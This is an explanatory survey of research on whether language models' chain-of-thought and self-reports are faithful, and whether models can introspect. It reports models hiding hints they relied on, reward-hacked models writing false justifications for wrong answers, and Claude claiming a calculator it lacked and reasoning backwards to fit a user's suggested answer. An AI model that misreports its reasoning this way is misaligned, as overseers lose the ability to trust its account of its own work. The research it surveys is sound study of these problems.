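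In the truncation test, the researchers cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If the model gives the same final answer without any reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce that answer. In the corruption test, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. The written steps clearly affected its answer, because after 24% was changed to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

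Lanham and colleagues summarized each test with the area over a curve. Let $m(x)$ be the share of cases in which the model gives its original answer when it has only the first fraction $x$ of its reasoning. The score is

$$\mathrm{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(x)\,dx$$

A score of 0 means the reasoning never changed the answer. If 40% of answers matched with no reasoning and the share rose in a straight line to 100%, the score would be 0.30. For the corruption test, $x$ is the fraction of the reasoning before the mistake.

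| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Truncation score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Mixed exams (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% on the three sets of school science questions. On logic questions, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

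On seven of the eight sets, the larger model relied on its reasoning less than a 13-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues describe this as larger models giving less faithful reasoning. This is slightly harsh, because a larger model can often answer an easy question without any working. A person who knows that 7 times 8 is 56 but has to show her working will write steps that didn't affect her answer, and those steps needn't misdescribe anything. The researchers note that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful.

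They also checked two less obvious ways in which reasoning could mislead. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether extra text helped merely by giving the model more room to compute, and accuracy didn't improve. They then had another model paraphrase the reasoning, in case the original wording hid useful information, and accuracy barely changed. When the reasoning helped, its content seems to have been responsible.

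A biased chain of thought could still pass all these tests. If a pattern in the examples leads the model to write an argument for (A), and the model then follows that argument, cutting the argument short will change the answer. The answer depends on the reasoning, but the reasoning omits the pattern that led to it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no separate view of the model's internal process to compare with its reasoning. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) makes the same point about such tests in general.

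### Reasoning models and their hints

By early 2025 several companies had released reasoning models, trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering. There was some reason to expect these models to report their reasons more accurately, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned the cues that swayed them significantly more often than ordinary models.

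Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, by adding hints to exam questions. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to a system, followed by the answer. The researchers first checked that the model had used the hint, then checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

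| Hints that the model used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint | DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| All types, on average | 25% | 39% |
| Unauthorized access and similar | 41% | 19% |

R1 mentioned hints more often overall but less often when they were improper, so neither model was consistently more honest. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

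The researchers then tried to make Claude mention hints more often by training it on difficult maths and programming problems, which should have made its reasoning more useful to it. The rate at which it mentioned them rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead, for example that fish increases the risk of cancer.

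Anthropic cautioned that the hints were contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. A model may be less able to leave out its true reasons when it has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem.

#### The same hints in 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of responses that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

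Much of the apparent progress in models' openness about their reasons may come from how researchers score responses. R1, which had scored 39% in 2025, scored 74.8% when Young retested it. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. The fairest comparison is between R1 and its successor, because Young scored both, and the successor scored 15 points higher.

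*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates a reasoning model's chain of thought from the answer it then gives the user. In 55.4% of cases where a hint had an influence, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the answer didn't. In 11.8%, neither did. A user who reads only the answer would therefore get a much worse account of the model's reasons than one who also reads the chain of thought.

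Exam questions with planted hints are unlike most of what people ask models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, and found that the strongest models could identify their own illogical steps when asked about them separately. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a way to look for the causes of a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. An investigating model reads 30 responses to the same prompt and looks for something unexpected. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments and measures how often the behaviour appears in each. A separate judge scores how well the results support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs one or two dollars and never relies on the studied model's own account of its behaviour.

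### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In all these experiments, researchers inferred what influenced a model by changing its input. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made up of 30 million features that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, and tested the results by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

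Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit. In the first, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5, much as people remember that 6 and 9 make 15. Claude then combines the two results to get 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

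Claude answered 95 and then gave its schoolbook account of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The researchers traced that answer too and found the same features as before. Claude's account is partly right because one path does combine the 6 and the 9. But the traced computation doesn't carry a 1, and the account leaves out the rough estimate.

The last-digit features also appear where nobody has asked for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to predict the year, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active there. When the researchers replaced it with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add, rather than the feature merely accompanying addition. Other models also use unfamiliar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni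 and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of spiral and proposed that they add by manipulating it.

Tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The addition example therefore shows that Claude can misdescribe its own method, but not how often it does.

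### From false reports to "models cannot introspect"

These results rule out taking a model's explanation at face value. They are not enough to show that models cannot introspect at all, though some readers draw that conclusion. It would require evidence that no report ever draws on the state it describes.

The same model can report its reasons accurately on one problem and inaccurately on another. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and their tracing showed that it worked out the root of 64, as it had written. A second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the tracing found no sign of a real calculation. In a third version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The cosine had to be multiplied by 5 to get the final answer, so Claude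 worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one, but on the square root problem it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

But a model can write out its working accurately without introspecting. When a person does long division on paper, the record is faithful because each line depends on the one before, not because she has observed her own mind. The same applies to a chain of thought that a model actually uses. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is a better test of introspection because it came after the answer and had to describe a computation that was never written down.

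The hint studies have a different weakness as evidence against introspection. A model may leave out a hint because it can't tell that the hint mattered, or because its training favours answers that appear independently reasoned. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A general inability to report influences wouldn't produce such a large difference. When a model mentions a hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, that also looks more like selective omission than ignorance.

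A perfect score would not have established introspection either. The hint is in the prompt, so anyone who reads that a Stanford professor recommends (A) and sees the model choose (A) can guess that the hint influenced the choice. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment that shows how to expose this kind of guess. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Slightly less than a third eventually mentioned his hint. But some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. They were choosing the more plausible cause, so even the people who named the right hint may not have noticed its effect.

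A comparable test of a model would check whether it also claims to have used hints that made no difference. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* accounted for such false positives and found that reasoning models still had an advantage. A stricter test would keep the cause out of the text so that the model couldn't infer it by reading. The 2025 experiments with planted concepts tried to do this.

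The sceptics' best argument extends Anthropic's guess about Claude's sums to explanations in general. Human explanations supply a plausible reason for almost anything, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its own computation correctly. The sceptics therefore assume by default that a model's sensible account of itself is confabulated, even if it turns out to be true. However, this argument is about what models are likely to learn, and it doesn't show that they couldn't learn to describe their computation correctly. The numbers that Claude computes while adding 36 and 59 remain available at later positions in the text, including those where it explains how it got 95.

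## Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does, 2023 to 2025

When a model describes itself correctly, it may have inferred the description from its own output or repeated something written about AI systems. Philosophers want to know whether the description could also come from privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without having to observe their own behaviour.

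In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long argued that language models might acquire something like introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) summarises his argument. He accepted that models' self-reports were unreliable, since models learn to reproduce text from sources such as the internet, not to describe themselves accurately. But he thought their ability to represent their own uncertainty was already a rudimentary form of introspection, and he proposed training them to predict their own internal states.

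### Questions that researchers can mark

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed experiments to investigate whether an AI system's statements about pain or desire could ever count as evidence that it has them. Nobody can check the answer to "Do you feel pain?", so they suggested training a model on questions about itself whose answers researchers can check. The model might have to say which of two topics it knows more about, whether it wrote a given passage, or which part of a prompt most influenced its answer.

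The researchers would leave whole categories of questions out of the training, then test the model on the omitted categories. If a model trained only on questions about its own accuracy could then say which text had influenced it, it would have learned more than a list of answers. Good results on categories very different from those in the training would give some reason to hope that the ability extends to questions whose answers nobody can check.

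A model could pass such a test without introspecting if it had read descriptions of itself or of similar models. It could also write many answers on a topic and judge its competence from those. Perez and Long therefore proposed removing such descriptions from the training text and limiting how much a model can reason in writing before it answers.

They also proposed a control. A second copy of the model would train only on questions about the world, including impersonal versions of the questions about itself, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" Researchers would then ask both copies whether they have desires, for example, and compare the odds of a "yes":

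$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{self}}/(1-p_{\text{self}})}{p_{\text{control}}/(1-p_{\text{control}})}$$

If the control answers yes 20% of the time and the copy trained on questions about itself answers yes 50% of the time, the ratio of their odds is 1/0.25, or 4. Perez and Long would take a ratio well above 1 as a sign that introspective evidence supports the "yes". This seems optimistic, because the training might have changed the model's answer only by making it more likely to talk about itself. Comșa and Shanahan object that researchers could find evidence for a "mysterious" introspective faculty without knowing how it connects the model's states to its reports.

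Perez and Long weren't confident that the plan would work. The idea of a control still proved useful, because it also applies to questions unrelated to moral status. Researchers can compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model that has the same evidence, as Kadavath and colleagues had done on a small scale in 2022.

### Two models predict one

Felix Binder and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024). His co-authors included Perez, Long and Miles Turpin, whose experiments a year earlier had shown models rationalising answers they gave for other reasons.

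The researchers recorded how one model, M1, answered ordinary questions, such as whether a company should charge customers for software updates. They then trained M1 to answer hypothetical questions about its own answers, such as whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option or what the second character of its answer would be. They trained another model, M2, on the same facts about M1, and tested both models' predictions about M1 on sets of questions that neither had trained on. If M1 had only learned its own habits from the examples, M2 should have been able to learn them too.

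Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. The other models in the study also predicted themselves better than a second model could. Because the advantage held in both directions, it can't be explained by one model being the better predictor, as the 2022 result could. The researchers also changed a model's behaviour through further training, and it still predicted itself accurately, although some of what it had learned about itself was out of date.

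However, the ability didn't extend to more complex tasks or to tasks very different from those used in training, and Comșa and Shanahan describe the advantage as small and limited to short tasks. It also seemed to depend on training the models to predict their own responses. In 2023, Angelica Chen and colleagues had asked models without this training what they would say in hypothetical situations, and the models failed.

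#### Is simulation introspection?

M1 may have predicted its answers by starting to produce them. If a model was asked for the second character of its answer to a question about the capital of France, it could answer the question as usual in its activations, get "Paris", and report "a". A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong discussion of the experiment, suspected that the training had only taught the models to ignore the word "suppose". Another replied that people learn about themselves this way too, and can find out something about their values by imagining themselves in the trolley problem, where they must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.

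The second commenter has a point. M2 can't run M1's computation, so simulation gives M1 a real advantage over anyone who has only seen its past answers. Simulation would also explain why the advantage was limited to short tasks, since a model can more easily work out one word in advance than a whole story. But M1 can predict its answer this way without knowing the reasons for it, just as a person can predict that she will order the fish without knowing why she prefers it. For this reason, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, call simulation "only a very specific and limited kind of introspection."

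### Habits that nobody described to the model

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risk-seeking decisions or writing insecure code, without ever describing the habit. When they asked one model how it tended to choose between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". A model trained on insecure code described its own code as insecure. The questions included no examples of the models' choices, so the models weren't inferring the habit from behaviour they could see.

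*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* says that this result requires the models to use privileged access to their own internals, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) suggest that the original training text may already have connected unsafe code with people's reports of writing dangerous code, so training on one could make the other more likely. Plunkett and colleagues raise the related possibility that the training that made a model risk-seeking also made it describe itself that way.

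Researchers later looked for the mechanism. In one experiment, they taught a model the risk-seeking habit using only a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to its activations, and the model was still aware of the habit. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that a single pattern, specific to the habit, was enough to produce the self-description. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the steering-vector result as a sign of an introspective mechanism. The result does suggest that the habit and the description share a cause inside the model. But a pattern that means something like "risk" could push a model towards both risky lotteries and the word "risk-seeking" without the model detecting anything about itself.

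#### Randomly assigned preferences

Plunkett and colleagues gave models preferences that no text could have connected with a description. They had GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, make decisions on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose whichever option had the higher score, where $w_i$ is the weight on an attribute and $x_i$ is the option's value on it:

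$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, and two condos are equal on every other attribute. The first has values of 0.9 for floor area and 0.8 for ceiling height, so it scores 72 − 48 = 24. The second has values of 0.5 and 0.1 and scores 40 − 6 = 34, so Macbeth chooses it over the first, which is larger and has a higher ceiling.

The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights it had learned from those choices. The estimates correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In separate conversations that showed none of the choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

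| Correlation with the weights the trained model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, before training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports from the model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were nearly useless, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense about what people want in a condo. The trained GPT-4o's reports explained about 29% of the variation in its weights. After further training on the correct weights for half the characters, its reports explained about 55% of the variation for the other half.

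The further training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine for themselves, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This looks like the ability Perez and Long had hoped for, one that extends beyond the questions used in training. But this result is less conclusive than those for random weights, because common sense could shape both a model's choices and its reports.

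The experiment makes Song and colleagues' explanation of the insecure-code result much less plausible here, since no book connects Macbeth with a dislike of high ceilings. But it doesn't rule out the other explanation. Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting, and that training on choices might, as a side effect, have created a tendency to report the right weights.

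The models could report their preferences without observing their own choices, but the experiment doesn't show that they had information an outsider couldn't get. The researchers measured the weights by watching the models choose, and an outsider could have done the same.

### Models that are almost twins

Song and colleagues thought that Binder's comparison did not separate introspection from similarity. M1 and M2 came from different training data and perhaps learn in different ways, so M1 might have predicted its own behavior better than M2 did just because M2 was less like it. In the same way, a woman's identical twin may well predict her choices better than a stranger could, without any access to her mind. To show introspection, a model would have to predict itself better than a very similar model could.

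Song and colleagues looked for such an advantage in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were nearly identical, such as copies of the OLMo model whose training had started from different random numbers. The models judged pairs of sentences that differ slightly, with only one grammatical, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model's probabilities give a direct measure of which sentence it favours:

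$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(\text{sentence 1}) - \log P(\text{sentence 2})$$

The researchers also used eight prompts to ask each model which sentence was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable. The probabilities of the possible replies gave a second measure of the model's preference. If model A can introspect, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than those of model B, even when A and B are almost the same. They used the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough for a difference to show.

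The researchers found that a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. The replies were also a poor guide to any model's probabilities, with correlations that never exceeded 0.25. Asking the models and reading their probabilities both identified the grammatical sentence well above chance, so the models hadn't misunderstood the questions. Reading the probabilities worked better for models below 70 billion parameters, while asking worked better for larger ones.

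Grammar might require an unusually sophisticated kind of introspection, so the researchers also tested simple word prediction. Each model chose which of two words better continued a text, with 4,000 items drawn from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings had no correct answer, so the models had less reason to agree with each other, and any real advantage a model had in knowing itself would have been easier to see. The researchers found no such advantage there either, or when they looked only at the largest models.

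This is good evidence that asking an ordinary model about a sentence doesn't reveal its own probabilities in particular. It doesn't directly contradict Binder's result, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves. They also say that larger commercial models might do better, which they couldn't test because most companies don't release the necessary probabilities. They showed that a comparison between two quite different models can't establish privileged access unless it accounts for how similar the models are.

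### Games instead of reports

Ackerman (2025) avoided self-reports entirely in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, arguing that models are trained on so much introspective writing that they can produce convincing examples from memory. Psychologists who study animals infer confidence from behavior instead. A monkey can't say how confident it is, but it can skip a test it expects to fail. In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman contrasts this approach with those of Binder and Song, who tested whether models' explicit predictions matched their outputs.

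In the Delegate Game, a model can either answer each hard question itself or delegate it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The goal is to maximize the team's score. A model that can use an internal signal of confidence should delegate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test. It might also delegate questions that look hard to anyone, so Ackerman adjusted for subject, length, human ratings of difficulty and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Any remaining link between past mistakes and delegation would suggest that the model had used information about itself.

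The link was real but weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest correlation after these adjustments was 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. When Ackerman measured uncertainty from the models' token probabilities instead of their past mistakes, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5. Like Binder's second model, the adjustments account for what an outsider could have guessed, but they are less strict because an outsider could also use clues that aren't on Ackerman's list.

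The models also made mistakes about themselves that an outsider could avoid. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models, for instance, delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, tended to answer questions that they should have delegated. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better of the two members would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

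In the Second Chance Game, the prompt states that the model's previous answer was wrong, doesn't show that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt stated that the response had been lost in transmission. If $c_w$ is the share of answers that change after "wrong" and $c_l$ the share that change after "lost", the score is

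$$\frac{c_w - c_l}{1 - c_l}$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers after "lost" and 50% after "wrong" scores 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, out of a possible 1. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. Some could have changed them by adding randomness or choosing an option they considered implausible. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these explanations could account for on either set of multiple-choice questions.

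If those results hold up, some commercial models could predict their own answers without the special training that Binder's models needed. Ackerman didn't check whether a different model could have guessed the avoided answers equally well, so the results are evidence of self-prediction but not of privileged access. The less certain a model had been of its first answer, the more likely it was to change it. This is odd, because a model that was simulating its old answer should find a confident one easier to identify and avoid.

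### Guessing one's own temperature

Researchers also disagreed about what would count as introspection. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* says that the concept is hard to define but that much depends on it, including how seriously to take models' reports about their mental lives. In June 2025 Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan of Google DeepMind offered a deliberately modest definition. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Shanahan had argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything.

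Comșa and Shanahan tried it on two examples. In one, they asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no way to do. They rejected the whole description as an imitation of how people talk about writing, with no relevant connection to how the model had produced the poem.

In the other example, Gemini had to say whether its sampling temperature was high or low. A higher temperature makes the output more random, so the text is more surprising. Temperature is the same kind of constant that Jiang and colleagues used to correct a model's confidence, but here the software applies it each time it picks a token. The user sets it separately for each conversation, so a model can't have learned it in training, and the model has no direct access to the setting.

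When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one and sometimes answered about body temperature instead. It did better when they had it write a sentence about elephants first and then estimate the temperature from that sentence. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

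The temperature affected the sentence Gemini wrote, which in turn affected its report of the temperature. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that this was a minimal but genuine case of introspection, although they acknowledged that Gemini wasn't always right.

#### What an outsider could have done

Song, Mahowald and Hu, joined by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, replied within months in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They compare Gemini to a person who wakes up, reads the thermometer that someone used to take her temperature while she slept, and correctly says that she has a fever. Her temperature caused her report, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

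Under one proposed definition, introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any method that takes the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The practical rationale is that introspection would be valuable in AI because a model's reports could replace an outside evaluator, and a report that the evaluator could have produced just as easily adds nothing. The definition's proponents concede that it doesn't fit every intuition, and that it might need to exclude very low-level facts, such as the value of a single neuron.

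Gemini's correct guesses about the two elephant sentences meet the causal definition but not the outsider one, since a reader could easily have told which was which. To test how accurate such guesses are, the researchers had four GPT and Gemini models write factual, crazy or ordinary sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*) at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

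In a second experiment, each model judged its own temperature immediately after writing a sentence, and then all four models judged the temperature used for sentences that they or the others had written. The models were no better at judging themselves than at judging each other, and none of the judgments were more accurate than guessing.

This last result weakens the example more than it weakens the causal definition, which requires an accurate report, so a guess that is right half the time by luck doesn't meet it either. The result also makes the comparison with outsiders less informative, because two predictors that both fail will look equal. The thermometer case is a better argument than the experiment, because the thermometer's report is accurate and has the right cause but still seems not to be introspection.

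A model could in principle have an advantage even here. It could compare the words the software picked with the probabilities the model had given them, and infer a high temperature if many of the words were improbable. An outsider would have to estimate those probabilities. Nothing in the results suggests that the four models made this comparison.

If M1 predicts its answer in Binder's experiment by simulating it, an outsider can learn the same thing with about the same amount of computation by asking M1 the original question. Read literally, the outsider definition would then exclude self-simulation, even though *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* cites Binder's result as evidence of privileged access. A model would have a clear advantage only if it could predict something about a long answer without producing it, which Binder's models struggled to do.

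#### Who is introspecting?

The philosopher Daria Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that the causal definition leaves out the subject who introspects. In Zakharova's view, introspection requires someone who persists through the process, while a chatbot's apparent continuity is an illusion, like a diary that a novelist writes for a character. A person who introspects also can't be wrong about *whose* state she has noticed, but Gemini could be, because its judgment about the temperature rests on text that another system could just as well have written. Comșa and Shanahan had partly anticipated this problem. They noted that any model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies, so they asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single response to reduce the difficulty.

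Zakharova also objects that the modest definition is too broad, because many systems monitor and regulate themselves but clearly don't introspect. A laptop that dims its screen when the battery is low would be an example. This is a good reason to want a stricter definition, but the requirement of a persistent subject is hard to test. Comparing a model with an outsider at least gives researchers something to measure. It also rules out some of the same cases, since a model that judges itself from public text has no advantage over an outsider.

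Neither definition has settled the question. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) calls them "thin" and "thicker". Jack Lindsey of Anthropic set out four criteria of his own for the 2025 concept-planting experiments. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) says researchers often treat privileged access as a prerequisite for introspection but still debate whether language models have it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of the wider field, finds it unclear whether models are capable of genuine metacognition or only simulate memorised patterns.

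### The case that machines may do it better

Cappelen and Dever (2024) went much further than the experimenters, arguing in *Introspective Machines* that language models may already have genuine introspective abilities and may even be better at introspection than people. Much of their case consists of replies to five objections.

One objection is that the training data contains no direct route to self-knowledge. The results with random weights, published the following year, support the reply to this objection, because the models learned to report weights that appeared nowhere in the data. Another objection is that a model's knowledge is static, while the mental states it would have to report change. This seems weak, since a report could depend on the model's activations, which aren't static.

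Critics also point out that models deny having an inner life, and that they might imitate language without understanding it. The denials are poor evidence, as were LaMDA's claims to be aware, because post-training can produce either. The charge of imitation fits Gemini's story about reading its poem aloud, but it fits Ackerman's games less well, because a model deciding whether to pass a question to a teammate has no obvious human text to copy.

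The remaining objection, that reinforcement learning distorts self-reports, is the most serious in practice. A model could detect its own state and still report something else because its training rewarded that answer. This objection doesn't show that introspection is impossible.

Cappelen and Dever's boldest claim is that models' skill at recognising patterns may let them develop better theories of mind than people have, and so introspect more reliably. Some philosophers think people understand themselves by applying to their own behaviour the same theory they use on others, and Comșa and Shanahan's definition allows for that. But a better theory of mind isn't enough under the outsider definition, because a third party with the same theory could reach the same conclusions.

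There is also little evidence yet that models' theories of themselves are especially good. In the Delegate Game, many models relied on clues that were poor guides to what they themselves would find difficult. Decision weights allow a rough comparison with people. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80. Their models scored 0.54 and 0.50 before training on correct reports, and 0.74 and 0.75 afterward.

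## Planting a concept inside a model and asking what it notices, 2025

Plunkett and colleagues could check a model's account of its preferences because they had assigned them. A passing internal state is harder to check, because nobody normally knows what a given pattern of activations means, so researchers usually have nothing to compare the model's answer with. To get around this, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern whose meaning he knew to a running model and then asked the model what it noticed. Anthropic published the study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, on 29 October 2025, and it came out again as a paper in January 2026.

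According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, the idea came partly from Golden Gate Claude. In 2024 Anthropic researchers had found the activations that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened them until Claude brought almost every answer back to the bridge. The model mostly gave no sign that anything was wrong. But when a user asked for an apple pie recipe without the bridge, it wrote that the bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking, and then "Whoops, let me start over". It could have noticed the mistake by reading its own sentence. Lindsey wondered whether a model could also detect what had caused the mistake.

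### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria, the first three of which are accuracy, grounding and internality. Accuracy means that the description is true, which rules out Claude's claim that it adds numbers by carrying the 1. Grounding means that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model may fail this criterion, because it may have learned the phrase in training. Internality means that the state influences the description within the model, rather than through text the model has already written. Gemini's guesses about its sampling temperature fail here even when they are right, because Gemini inferred the temperature from a sentence it had written about elephants.

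The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define precisely. Lindsey requires the model to have represented the fact about its own state before or while it writes the report. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever makes it say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation then produces "love". The report is accurate, it depends on the stimulation, and no earlier text revealed the word. But the model could have written "love" without first representing that it was thinking about love.

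He couldn't observe such a representation directly, which he lists as an important limitation. Instead, he tested for it indirectly by asking a question that the model couldn't answer just by being pushed towards the planted concept. A push towards "love" can lead the model to complete "I am thinking about" with that word, but it doesn't obviously lead the model to say "yes" when asked whether it detects an unexpected thought. For that, the model needs some internal sign that the thought is there, or at least that something is out of place.

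Grounding is close to Comșa and Shanahan's causal definition, which Lindsey considered too weak on its own. He found the outsider definition more compelling because it excludes whatever a reader could infer from the transcript. He also preferred to call Binder's results self-modelling, because they concern what a model would do in some situation, not its current state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since applied all four of his criteria and, like Lindsey's work, has only indirect evidence for the last.

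### How concept injection works

The researcher first needs a pattern of activations that represents a concept. One way to get it is to give the model two texts that differ in a single respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. For "betrayal", according to Transformer, the texts were two very similar sentences, one about a man who keeps his friend's secret and one about a man who doesn't. The subtraction removes what the two have in common and leaves a list of numbers, or vector, for the concept.

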